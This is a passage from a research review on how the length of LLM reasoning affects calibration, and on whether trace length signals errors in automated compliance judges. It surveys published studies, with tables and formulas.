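| Accuracy rises, confidence rises more | 80% → 84% | 85% → 95% | 5 → 11 points |
| Accuracy stays flat, confidence rises | 80% → 80% | 85% → 95% | 5 → 15 points |
| Accuracy falls, confidence stays flat | 80% → 76% | 85% → 85% | 5 → 9 points |

Confidence cannot exceed 100%, which limits how much a larger reasoning budget can increase overconfidence. A judge that already reports 95% confidence on average can add at most five points, so if its accuracy rises by more than five points, its overconfidence must shrink.

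### Where accuracy rose

Mei and colleagues' results on graduate-level science questions show the clearest improvement in calibration for question answering. Accuracy rose by 10.8 points and calibration error fell by 5.5, so if all of that error was overconfidence, mean confidence rose by about five points. The models also broke the answer format more often at higher effort, especially on science questions, so the sets of scored answers may differ slightly between effort levels.

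The same formula applies to the forecasting results. Each range should contain the truth 90% of the time, so stated confidence is fixed at 90%, and accuracy is the share of ranges that do contain it. Between low and high effort, that share rose from 65.4% to 72.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 69.9% to 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 63.1% to 65.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort, with 78.4%, and fell to 76.0% at high. With 1,000 questions, only the gain for Opus is clearly larger than chance variation. Its ranges also scored better on a measure that penalises width, so it did not improve just by giving wider ranges. At high effort, it was still overconfident by more than 17 percentage points.

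*ThinkJev* (Ding, Yang and Liu, 2026) reports the test closest to compliance judging. Models chose from a fixed list of options in tasks such as routing customer requests, deciding whether one statement follows from another, and comparing dates. For each decision, the researchers sampled one reasoning trace, cut it at several points, added a standard closing sentence at each cut, and read the probability of each option. Every budget was therefore tested on the same cases, using a shorter or longer part of the same trace.

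For Qwen3.5-27B, accuracy over 8,359 decisions was 61.8% with no reasoning, 62.7% after 256 tokens, 77.4% after 1,024 and 82.7% after the full trace of up to 4,096 tokens. The first 256 tokens added less than one percentage point, so a platform that allows only a short trace may pay for reasoning tokens that barely improve accuracy.

The raw probabilities also became more extreme. Ding and colleagues corrected them by temperature scaling, and the fitted temperature rose from 1.61 with no reasoning to 4.07 after the full trace. In a decision between two options, the correction would lower a raw probability of 99% to about 95% with no reasoning and to about 76% after the full trace. With a separate correction for each budget, calibration error stayed between 0.017 and 0.036. A platform that changes its judge's budget would have to refit the correction.

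Ding and colleagues conclude that the longer the model reasons, the more its raw confidence overstates its accuracy. They do not report the gap between raw confidence and accuracy at each budget, and the fitted temperatures suggest that it widened but don't prove it. The gap could have been as large as 38 points with no reasoning, but it could not exceed 17.3 points after the full trace, when accuracy was 82.7%.

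### Calibration drift and early commitment

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) propose in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that more reasoning first improves calibration and then damages it. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions, such as how many days a frog needs to climb a wall if it slides back every night. They set the reasoning budget with four prompts, which asked the model to answer directly, write two or three sentences of reasoning, work step by step, or explore several approaches and check its work. The model then stated its confidence from 0 to 1.

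The mean confidence in the table is the sum of the reported accuracy and gap.

| Budget | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap | Reported calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points | 0.015 |

The gap halved between no reasoning and heavy reasoning. Confidence was already so high that it could hardly rise, while accuracy rose by 28 points. This is the opposite of the paper's main claim, which rests on the calibration error. But the reported calibration errors cannot be right if they describe the same answers as the gaps, because calibration error can never be smaller than the size of the gap:

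$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m w_m\,|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m| \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_m w_m(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)\Bigr| = |\text{gap}|,$$

where $w_m$ is the share of answers in bin $m$. With no reasoning, the gap is 0.493 and the reported error is 0.044.

Only the step from light to medium reasoning fits the idea of drift. Accuracy fell by about eight points, confidence rose by about one, and the gap between them widened by nine. Hiremath and Hiremath put the number of usable answers at 40 to 50 per budget. With so few answers, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about seven points, so the drop could easily be chance. Only 42% of all responses were usable, and the share may have differed between budgets. Hiremath and Hiremath ran the larger Llama-3.3-70B only without reasoning, so its results provide no evidence about budgets.

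Their explanation for drift, which they call hypothesis lock-in, is more useful than the data. The model settles on an answer in its first few sentences, and each later sentence depends on those before it, so the rest of the trace mostly adds support for that answer. The model then reads a long, consistent argument and reports high confidence. In the extreme case, the answer never changes, so the first guess determines accuracy and every rise in confidence widens the gap between confidence and accuracy.

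A judge that opens its trace on the ginger tea listing with "this is a medical claim" could similarly keep finding reasons for a violation without returning to whether an anecdote counts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes similar behaviour in factual question answering, where models that reasoned for longer sometimes invented details to support a wrong first answer. Lock-in was far from complete in Hiremath and Hiremath's own experiment, though, because Llama had to revise some of its first guesses for its accuracy to rise from 46% to 74%.

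They also propose a stopping rule, CABStop. At intervals during the trace, the system asks for an answer and a confidence $\hat{p}_t$, and estimates the chance $\hat{\alpha}_t$ that the answer is correct, for example from the agreement among five continuations. It stops at the first point where

$$\hat{p}_t - \hat{\alpha}_t > \delta,$$

with a suggested $\delta$ of 0.10. Hiremath and Hiremath have not tested the rule, and they point out that it fails when all the continuations agree on the same wrong answer. Their results reveal another problem. The average gap was above 0.10 at every budget, so even with a perfect estimate of accuracy the rule would often stop at the first check, including on questions that more reasoning would have corrected. The proof that the rule is optimal assumes that accuracy has stopped improving, which the system cannot know in advance.

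### Where accuracy hardly changed

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked nine reasoning models for population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. For each statistic, the models gave an estimate and a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level. Higher effort made the ranges wider relative to the estimates, but across all the models it did not significantly change how often the ranges contained the true value or how accurate the estimates were.

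Unusable answers can distort comparisons between effort levels. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no usable answer to 88.8% of the questions because it used up its 2,000-token budget before reaching one. Its median error on the rest was 5.9%. At high effort it answered everything, and its median error was 24.2%. These medians are hard to compare because the low-effort figure covers only the few questions it finished, which were probably easier. GPT-5.2 had a more stable response rate, and its median error fell from 70.6% at low effort to 39.0% at medium and 37.3% at high. The average across models therefore hides at least one real improvement.

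Mei and colleagues found that a larger reasoning budget can also leave calibration almost unchanged or make it worse. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that the models already answered well, neither accuracy nor calibration changed much. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose, but calibration error rose by more. If that error was overconfidence, average confidence must have risen by the sum of the two increases.

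In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B estimated how much confidence to place in the work of AI agents, a task closer to judging than question answering is. Its calibration error was 0.08 at low effort, 0.09 at medium and 0.08 at the highest setting, although token use nearly doubled. Its ability to tell good work from bad also barely changed. Even the low setting used about 5,300 tokens, so this test doesn't show what the first part of the reasoning contributed.

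Forcing a model to continue after it has finished reasoning doesn't reliably improve calibration either. Yoon and colleagues appended "Wait" to reasoning models' finished traces and let them continue, but the models' Brier scores on factual questions did not consistently improve. The added text may only repeat what the model has already considered. Calibration had generally improved as the models wrote their original traces, so cutting a trace short can remove useful reasoning.

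Forced continuation might also behave differently from reasoning that the model produces without forcing. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) compared the two in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and found similar accuracy at similar lengths. Accuracy was 52.1% for natural traces and 52.4% for forced ones at 8,000 to 10,000 tokens, and 47.3% and 48.2% at 12,000 to 16,000 tokens. The match is weak evidence that forcing is harmless, because harder problems may explain the decline in the natural traces.

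### Overrating what experts believe

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports that larger reasoning budgets cause overconfidence, but it measures a different kind of confidence. The UN climate panel's reports label many statements with the experts' confidence in them, from low to very high. Lacombe and colleagues hid the labels on 300 statements and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict them. They also asked it to predict how the World Health Organization's cancer agency had rated the strength of the evidence that various substances and exposures cause cancer.

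With the levels coded from 0 (low) to 3 (very high), their bias compares the model's label $s_i$ with the experts' label $e_i$:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i - e_i).$$

The overconfidence gap instead compares the model's confidence in its own answer with how often that answer is right. A model can therefore overrate the experts' confidence without being overconfident itself, for example if it answers "high" when the experts chose "medium" but is only 50% sure of that answer.

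The bias on climate statements grew from +6% with no reasoning to +21.3% with a budget of 384 tokens. On the health set, it grew from +15.6% to +35.6% at 320 tokens. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576 tokens. On the health set, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% once the model reasoned.

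These results are good evidence that a reasoning budget can shift this model's ratings in one direction. A compliance judge that rates violations as minor, moderate or severe might likewise give higher ratings after more reasoning. Lacombe and colleagues did not test whether such a judge would also become too sure of its ratings.

They also gave the model a search tool, which raised its accuracy on the climate statements to 88.3%, and concluded that information matters more than reasoning. But the published climate reports print each label beside its statement, so the model may have found the answers by searching.

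### Sorting the results by accuracy

The table groups the main comparisons by how accuracy changed. For the forecasts, accuracy means the share of ranges that contained the true figure.

| Study and change of budget | Accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy rose** | | |
| Mei and colleagues, science questions, low to high | +10.8 points | Error fell by 5.5 points |
| Qin and Andriushchenko, Claude Opus 4.5, low to high | +7.2 points | Gap fell by 7.2 points |
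| Hiremath and Hiremath, none to heavy | +27.8 points | Gap fell by 24.8 points |
| Ding and colleagues, none to full trace | +20.9 points | Raw probabilities needed a stronger correction |
| **Accuracy changed little** | | |
| Mei and colleagues, StrategyQA, low to high | About the same | About the same |
| Mei and colleagues, SimpleQA, low to high | Slightly higher | Error rose by more than accuracy |
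| Hobor and colleagues, all models, low to high | No significant change | No significant change |
| **Accuracy fell** | | |
| Hiremath and Hiremath, light to medium | −7.9 points | Gap rose by 8.7 points |
| Lacombe and colleagues, health, none to 320 tokens | Lower with reasoning | Not measured, but ratings rose further above the experts' |

Stated confidence became better calibrated in the comparisons where accuracy rose substantially. The results for raw token probabilities are less reassuring, because these became more extreme even as accuracy rose by 21 points.

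### What this means for compliance judges

Several studies have varied how much a judge reasons, but they measured its accuracy rather than its calibration. More reasoning made some judges more accurate, including those that Liu and colleagues trained, but made almost no difference to the three rubric graders that Rao and Callison-Burch tested. When accuracy stays flat, any rise in an overconfident judge's mean confidence increases its overconfidence by the same amount. Rao and Callison-Burch did not record the reasoning judges' confidence, so it is unknown whether this happened to their graders.

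Chegini and colleagues came closest when they tracked safety judges' probabilities along the reasoning trace, but they did not report calibration at each point.

The effect on calibration probably depends on the rule. In Ding and colleagues' test, reasoning raised accuracy on date comparisons from 35.5% to 99.0%, so when a judge checks whether a refund request arrived within 30 days, its accuracy could rise far more than its confidence. On routine decisions, such as routing requests, accuracy rose only from 77.6% to 80.8%. Judgments of the ginger tea listing may be even harder to improve, because the difficulty is in interpreting the rule.

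## Does long reasoning mark a hard case or an unsure judge?

When no budget limits a judge's reasoning, the length of its trace varies widely from case to case. A platform can easily count the tokens, so length would be a convenient warning sign if it picked out the verdicts most likely to be wrong. That depends on whether harder cases get longer traces, whether longer traces go with lower confidence, and whether longer traces more often end in a wrong verdict. Each can be true without the others. For example, a judge might write at length about a policy with twelve exceptions, check them all correctly, and end up rightly confident.

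The evidence for the first claim includes a content-moderation experiment. For the other two, it comes from question answering.

### Close comparisons get longer traces

In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) compared how people and six reasoning models make moderation decisions. The 210,000 synthetic social media posts varied in the slur they used, swearing, topic, the author's race and gender, replies and likes. Each of 1,854 US adults saw a hate-speech policy modelled on X's and 15 random pairs of posts, and picked the post in each pair that was more likely to break the policy. The models then judged the same pairs. Davidson recorded how long each person took to click and how many reasoning tokens each model wrote.

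The study set the difficulty of each pair in advance. When only one post contains a racist slur, the slur settles the choice, but when both contain the same slur, the choice has to depend on something else, such as the topic or the replies. People took 31% longer on these matched pairs than on other pairs, and the models wrote more tokens, from 51% more for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 306% more for Qwen 3.5 9B. Summaries of Gemini's reasoning also mentioned the topic more often on matched pairs (95% of cases) than on other pairs (78%).

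Matched pairs in which neither post contains a slur were among the slowest to judge. People took 69% longer on them than on pairs where one post contained a racist slur and the other contained no slur, and the models wrote 109% to 1,009% more tokens. Two harmless posts about sport are hard to rank, but a judge that assessed them one at a time could quickly clear both. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning traces get longer when a comparison is close. Davidson leaves open whether the same holds when a judge assesses a single post, as most compliance judges do.

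### Strong in averages, weak for one case

Across individual pairs, the correlation between a person's response time and a model's token count was 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged over all pairs with the same combination of slurs, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Averaging over random groups of the same sizes left it at 0.14 to 0.19, so the rise came from grouping similar pairs.

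A simple model explains the difference. Suppose that a case's difficulty $d$ affects both the person's time and the model's token count, and that each also varies for unrelated reasons, with variances $\sigma_v^2$ for the person and $\sigma_u^2$ for the model. If one averages over $n$ cases of each kind, the unrelated variation shrinks and the correlation becomes

$$r_n = \frac{\sigma_d^2}{\sqrt{(\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_v^2/n)(\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_u^2/n)}}.$$

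With $\sigma_d^2 = 1$, $\sigma_v^2 = 14$ and $\sigma_u^2 = 1.5$, the correlation is 0.16 for single cases and 0.93 for averages of 100. Difficulty then accounts for one fifteenth of the variation in people's times, close to the 6.6% that post features explained in Davidson's data. The value of $\sigma_u^2$, which applies to the model, is invented.

A marketplace could therefore use average trace lengths to learn that customer anecdotes are harder to judge than explicit promises of a cure, and rewrite its rule accordingly. The length of a single trace is much weaker evidence of how hard a particular anecdote is. Some of that weakness comes from the human response times, which also depend on reading speed and distractions. Even a perfect measure of the main effects of the features Davidson varied would correlate with single response times at only about 0.26.

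The models' rate of agreement with people is more useful for sorting single cases. A model chose the same post as the person 75% to 95% of the time on the fifth of pairs where it wrote least, compared with 51% to 63% on the fifth where it wrote most. Chance would give 50%. But the task has no correct answers and only one person judged each pair, so a mismatch is not necessarily a mistake by the model. Davidson also did not measure the models' confidence.

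*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) provides some evidence that models are less certain where people disagree. The models it tested answered questions about court opinions and dissents, and chose "hard to say" more often when three human annotators had given conflicting answers.

### Longer traces are more often wrong

In question answering, wrong answers usually follow longer traces than right ones. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tested three reasoning models on four benchmarks of mathematics, expert knowledge and trivia. The median trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones, depending on the benchmark. These ratios pool the three models, so they partly reflect differences in how much each model writes. The lengths for right and wrong answers also overlapped heavily.

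Devic, Peale and colleagues (*Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, 2025) measured how well trace length separates right from wrong answers in six models, and Althoubi did the same for eight. In the table, an AUROC above 0.5 means answers with shorter traces are more often right.

| Study | Models and questions | AUROC of trace length |
|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | Three reasoning models, average of four benchmarks | 0.69 |
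| Devic and colleagues | OpenThinker2-32B, ten benchmarks | 0.62 to 0.81 |
| Althoubi | Eight models, open-answer mathematics | 0.76 to 0.97 |
| Althoubi | Eight models, multiple choice | 0.52 to 0.80 |

The multiple-choice results are the most relevant here because a compliance judge also chooses from a few fixed verdicts. At the low end of those results, reasoning length is almost useless as a signal.

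Length also worked less well outside MATH-500, the set of competition mathematics problems that Althoubi used to fit his combined scores. Its AUROC was 0.838 to 0.929 on MATH-500 and lower for every model on the other four benchmarks, by 0.079 to 0.220. No other signal he tested fell so much so consistently. A platform that finds length useful on one policy should therefore test it again before relying on it for another.

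The two studies disagree about whether the signal depends on reasoning training. Devic and colleagues found that length was a poor guide in the ordinary models they started with and became useful after reasoning training. But on MATH-500, Althoubi found no difference between reasoning models (0.872 on average) and the others (0.878), and the best result came from a Gemma model with no reasoning training. His explanation is that length varies a lot on competition mathematics, even for ordinary models, and much less on the knowledge questions that Devic and colleagues mostly used.

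These results alone don't show whether long reasoning reflects a hard question or a bad attempt at it. Devic and colleagues grouped 10,000 mathematics questions by difficulty, using ratings from GPT-4o, and longer reasoning still predicted errors within each group. The ratings are coarse, though, so questions in the same group still differ somewhat in difficulty.

Comparing repeated attempts at the same question gives a cleaner test because it holds difficulty constant. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that harder questions got longer traces, but that among attempts at one question the shorter ones were preferable. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that on several competition problems, accuracy first rose with length and then fell. Length therefore depends on both the question and how the attempt went.

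### Lowering confidence lengthens the trace

*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found a strong negative correlation between reasoning length and final confidence on tasks with several valid solutions, and Welch and colleagues found a negative correlation on questions about images. The first paper concludes that longer reasoning makes a model more cautious, but the correlation can't establish that, because a hard question could cause both the long reasoning and the low confidence.

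*On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether causation runs the other way by changing a model's internal confidence and measuring how much it then wrote. The experiments used three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions.

First, they found the points in each trace where the model proposed an answer and could have stopped. At each point, they added a sentence asking for a confidence from 0 to 9 and recorded the model's hidden state. They then subtracted the average hidden state at low-confidence points from the average at high-confidence points. The difference is a direction in the model's activations that raises the model's stated confidence when added and lowers it when subtracted.

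Finally, they let the models continue from a proposed answer partway through the trace while they applied this direction to every new token. Averaged over the three models, the effects were:

| Internal confidence | Change in remaining length | Change in further answer proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | −1,323 tokens | −4.2 |
| Lowered | +2,511 tokens | +4.8 |

Accuracy changed little at these settings. Raising confidence from the start of the trace shortened responses by 8% to 20%, but it lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. One model's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 80.8% to 75.8%.

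This is good evidence that an unsure model writes more, but a longer trace doesn't necessarily contain a serious alternative. Without steering, 84% to 89% of the traces contained only one proposed answer, repeated five to nine times on average.

Confidence also only partly explains when a model stops reasoning. A model's stated confidence in a proposed answer had a rank correlation of just 0.15 with whether it stopped there. Some traces ended with a remark that the model had already spent a lot of time, so a model can commit to an answer without being confident in it. Cheng and colleagues also point out that the experiment shows this internal direction can change reasoning length, but does not show how much models rely on it when nobody intervenes.

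### Why confidence can rise with every token and still be lower after long traces

As a judge reasons about a case, the probability of its eventual verdict tends to rise, but when different cases are compared, the longest traces tend to end with the lowest confidence. The invented figures below show how both can be true. Each row gives the probability of the eventual verdict at several points in the trace.

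| Listing | Before reasoning | After 200 tokens | After 1,000 tokens | After 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This tea cures arthritis" | 0.90 | 0.99 (ends) | – | – |
| "Supports healthy joints" | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.96 (ends) | – |
| The customer's mother's arthritis | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 (ends) |

The judge's confidence rises as it reasons about each listing, but longer traces end with lower confidence: 0.99 after 200 tokens, 0.96 after 1,000 and 0.90 after 3,000. This is because harder listings start at a lower confidence and take longer to settle. Cutting the 3,000-token trace to 200 tokens would leave its confidence at 0.60, so the extra reasoning made the judge more sure, although the finished traces alone might suggest the opposite.

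Real traces are less regular. On competition mathematics, *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) found that confidence rose clearly along traces that led to right answers, but rose less along traces that led to wrong ones and sometimes fell towards the end. Grünefeld and colleagues predicted errors on school mathematics from the first 300 tokens alone, with an AUROC of up to 0.801, so a platform may be able to flag a case before a long trace finishes.

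The final probabilities in the table are also further apart than they would be for many real judges. In Xu's fact-checking study, nearly every verdict ended with a probability close to 1. If all three listings ended at 0.999, their trace lengths would still differ, and length could then be a useful sign of doubt that the final probability no longer shows. None of these studies tested this on a compliance judge.

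### Habits, loops and padding

The length of a reasoning trace could also reflect what a model has learned to imitate. Palod and Stechly (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained small models from scratch on the steps that a search algorithm takes to solve mazes. The number of steps gives an exact measure of each maze's difficulty. On unfamiliar kinds of maze, the length of the models' traces was only loosely related to difficulty, and mainly when the mazes resembled the training data. The length of a judge's trace on an unusual policy might likewise reflect the judge's training more than the difficulty of the case.

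Davidson's experiment answers part of this objection. The posts shared one format, so longer inputs probably don't explain the longer traces, and the models probably hadn't memorised answers to those particular pairs. They may have learned a general habit of writing more about ambiguous comparisons, but as Davidson argues, length would still be just as informative about which comparisons are ambiguous.

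The link between length and error can arise without the length bias in GRPO, a common algorithm for training reasoning models. GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, which encourages long wrong answers and might create the link by accident. Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with standard GRPO and with a version that removes this division. Length's average AUROC rose from 0.558 before training to 0.585 with the standard version and 0.591 with the corrected one, so the link was weak in both cases.

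*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models often write too much about simple problems and too little about complex ones. If a judge does this, its longest traces will include many easy cases. Repetition can still be a sign of error. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), traces that ended in wrong answers were more repetitive on one of two reasoning tasks, even after adjusting for length, but there was no clear difference on the other.

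Braun and colleagues showed that extra tokens alone don't necessarily indicate doubt. They asked Gemma 4 simple questions, such as the colour of snow, and filled its reasoning block with up to 20,000 tokens of counting. The answers stayed the same, but several standard measures of uncertainty changed. Measures that sum uncertainty over all tokens rose, while those that average it fell towards the value for plain counting.

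Counts of hedging words have a similar weakness, since a longer trace has room for more of them. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, Althoubi found that the number of phrases such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.807. Once he removed the effect of length, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance. However, *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* found more hedging per character in wrong answers on one of its two tasks, even after adjusting for length.

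### Length can rank cases but cannot give a probability

Length can still help a platform decide which verdicts to review first. Suppose a judge gets 10% of its verdicts wrong and moderators check the 20% of verdicts with the longest traces. A random 20% would contain, on average, 20% of the errors. The table shows the share of errors that the longest 20% would contain if the logarithm of trace length were normally distributed for both right and wrong verdicts, with the same spread.

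| AUROC of trace length | Errors in the longest fifth |
|---|---|
| 0.52 (lowest multiple-choice result) | 22% |
| 0.69 (Braun and colleagues' average) | 41% |
| 0.80 (highest multiple-choice result) | 57% |

At an AUROC of 0.69, moderators would find about twice as many errors as in a random sample of the same size, but would still miss most of them.

Adding stated confidence improves the ranking. Devic and colleagues found that length and stated confidence were about equally good at predicting errors, and only loosely related to each other. They put both on a common scale and added them, which amounts to the score

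$$q_i = \frac{c_i - \bar{c}}{s_c} - \frac{\ell_i - \bar{\ell}}{s_\ell},$$

where $c_i$ is the stated confidence, $\ell_i$ is the trace length, and the bars and $s$ denote the mean and standard deviation over the set of cases. A higher score means that the answer is more likely to be right. For the 32-billion-parameter models, this score was the best of the three in 110 of 120 comparisons, and it needs no labelled cases. It may be less dependable on other models, since *SELFDOUBT*, which proposes a different measure based on hedging and self-checking in the trace, describes both length and stated confidence as inconsistent across models.

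Neither length nor the combined score is a probability. On the same pairs of posts, OpenAI's o3 wrote about 300 reasoning tokens on average and Qwen 3.5 9B about 2,100, so a trace of 1,000 tokens is long for one and short for the other. A platform could use labelled cases to measure how often verdicts at each length are right, but those rates may not hold for another judge. Althoubi fitted a score on Gemma-3 models, combining length with five other signals, and applied it to Olmo-3 models. Its calibration error was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a score fitted on Olmo-3. Most of the scores he transferred between model families still ranked answers well.

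A token count can therefore suggest which listings a moderator should see first, but not how many need review for the marketplace to accept only verdicts with more than a 93% chance of being right.

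## How can a judge reason and still report a usable probability?

A reasoning judge can report a more useful probability if it keeps some of its uncertainty from before reasoning, or if its training penalises false confidence. Both approaches have lowered calibration error, mostly on questions with one definite answer. The probability may need correcting again if the platform uses it to choose which cases get reasoning or which of several outputs to accept.

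The most direct test comes from *StartLux-Decision* (October 2026), which describes a family of decision models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model assigns a probability to every option on a fixed list, so it can serve as a compliance judge. The Instant models always answer directly, while the AutoThink models reason only when their confidence is low. The developers also wrote the main benchmark and ran the tests.

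### Mixing the probabilities from before and after reasoning

An AutoThink model starts with a direct verdict, which gives each option a probability $p_0$. If the top option reaches 0.9, the model reports $p_0$ and stops. Otherwise it writes a reasoning trace of up to 4,096 tokens, takes new probabilities $p_1$ at the end of the trace, and reports

$$p = 0.25\,p_0 + 0.75\,p_1.$$

One test case concerns a policy on data exports. The request is for eight records, and the case is under a legal hold. One rule sends every case under a legal hold to a human reviewer. The next rule approves small exports by people who have made few recently, and it exempts exports of fewer than 100 records from the legal-hold rule. The correct verdict is therefore "approve".

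In its direct verdict, the 27-billion-parameter (27B) model missed the exception and gave 0.567 to "escalate", 0.408 to "approve" and 0.026 to "deny". Since no option reached 0.9, the model reasoned for 159 tokens and found the exception, which raised the probability of "approve" to 0.995. It then reported a weighted average of the two "approve" probabilities, $0.25 \times 0.408 + 0.75 \times 0.995 = 0.848$. A second request under the same policy was for 3,332 records, so the exception did not apply. The model's direct verdict gave "escalate" 0.959, so it did not reason.

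When a trace ends in near-certainty, $p_1$ is close to 1 for the chosen verdict, so the reported confidence is about $0.75 + 0.25\,p_0$. The direct probability $p_0$ then determines how the reasoned verdicts rank by confidence, much as it did when Chegini and colleagues averaged the two probabilities equally. If reasoning overturns the direct verdict, the new verdict had a $p_0$ below 0.5, so its reported confidence stays below 0.875.

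The marketplace accepts a verdict without review only if its reported confidence is above about 0.93. For the ginger tea listing, a direct probability of 0.70 and a reasoned one of 0.99 give a reported confidence of 0.918, so the listing goes to a moderator. It would have skipped review on the reasoned probability alone. The marketplace would also review every verdict that changed after reasoning. That is sensible for a disputed anecdote but wasteful in a case like the data export, where the judge found a clear exception while reasoning.

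The developers chose the 75% weight because it gave the lowest, or nearly the lowest, Brier score on held-out cases. Compared with equal weights, it cut the 27B model's calibration error on held-out cases from 3.7 to 1.6 percentage points. But it raised calibration error by 0.8 to 2.0 points on the Decision Index, a collection of public benchmarks. A platform would therefore have to choose the weight using its own cases.

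### Results on generated decisions

The developers' benchmark, DecisionPivot, contains 7,800 cases in 13 families. A program generates the cases and computes the correct answers. Most cases come in pairs that differ in one detail, which changes the answer. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gets both cases right.

| Model size | Calibration error, Instant → AutoThink | Pair accuracy, Instant → AutoThink |
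|---|---|---|
| 4B | 7.3 → 2.4 points | 41.5% → 59.9% |
| 9B | 6.4 → 3.3 points | 47.5% → 59.9% |
| 27B | 5.1 → 5.2 points | 75.4% → 86.9% |

The 27B AutoThink model was underconfident on average, possibly because of the mixture formula. Reasoning corrected 1,783 of the model's wrong verdicts and made 94 right ones wrong. The new verdicts were therefore mostly right, but the formula keeps their confidence below 0.875.

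Reasoning helped most with calculation. On some tasks that depend on reading rules and clauses, the larger AutoThink model did worse than the Instant one.

| Task family (27B models) | Instant, pair accuracy | AutoThink, pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reconciling a ledger | 43% | 88% |
| Matching records to a filter | 46% | 84% |
| Finding schedule conflicts | 58% | 85% |
| Applying a policy to a case | 100% | 86% |
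| Judging the effect of a changed clause | 98% | 81% |

Reasoning may not have caused these losses, because the two variants also differ in attention design. In some layers of an Instant model, the representation of each word can draw on the words after it, so the model can process a rule in light of the question that follows. In an AutoThink model, the representation of each word can't draw on later words.

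This difference matters on MuSR, a benchmark of puzzles set in long stories. The 27B AutoThink model scored 11.8 points below the Instant one, but turning reasoning on in the AutoThink model raised its accuracy by only 0.5 points. The developers also trained models with different attention from the same starting point and on the same data. The left-to-right model scored 50.3 on MuSR, and those with the Instant design scored 55.8 to 64.9. Attention could also explain the drop from 100% to 86% on policy cases. Without a same-model comparison for that family, the drop is not evidence that reasoning makes models worse at reading rules.

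The available same-model comparisons show that reasoning greatly improves accuracy. Turning it on raised pair accuracy from 22.3% to 59.9% for the 9B AutoThink model and from 48.0% to 86.9% for the 27B one. Part of that gain made up for weak direct verdicts, since the 27B Instant model reached 75.4% without reasoning.

The best evidence on calibration from comparing methods on the same model comes from 2,986 held-out cases that resemble the training data. The table compares the model's probabilities after reasoning on every case with those from the full procedure, in which the model reasons only when unsure and then combines its probabilities from before and after reasoning.

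| AutoThink model, calibration error in points | After reasoning | After reasoning, with temperature scaling | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 8.1 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 9B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 27B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The full procedure was better calibrated than the uncorrected probabilities after reasoning, but temperature scaling did about as well. Any advantage the mixture has over temperature scaling would have to be in ranking, which temperature scaling doesn't change when there are two options.

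Low calibration error did not guarantee that a platform could act on the verdicts. To keep errors at or below 5%, it could accept about half of the verdicts from the 9B and 27B models but only 2% of those from the 4B model. Some of the 4B model's most confident direct verdicts were wrong, and the 0.9 threshold kept it from reconsidering them. If the platform accepted only reasoned verdicts, the share rose to 23%.

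Every DecisionPivot answer follows from the stated rules, so the benchmark does not test doubt about what a vague rule means.

### Choosing which cases get reasoning

Reasoning only when the direct verdict is uncertain can save most of the compute. On the held-out cases, this raised the 9B AutoThink model's accuracy by one point and used an average of 596 reasoning tokens per case. Reasoning about every case did not raise accuracy further.

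Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, tested the same idea in question answering without extra training. Each model answered directly and reasoned only if its confidence was low. They compared four measures of that confidence:

- the average probability of the answer's tokens
- the gap in probability between the top two options
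- the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was correct
- stated confidence

In realistic settings, the models were as accurate as when they reasoned on every question, while reasoning 25% to 30% less often. No confidence measure worked best for every model. The two based on the direct answer's probabilities worked well for GPT-OSS-20B, whose stated confidence often did worse than choosing at random which questions to reason about. For Qwen3-32B, asking the model whether its answer was true worked best. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, no measure consistently beat random choice.

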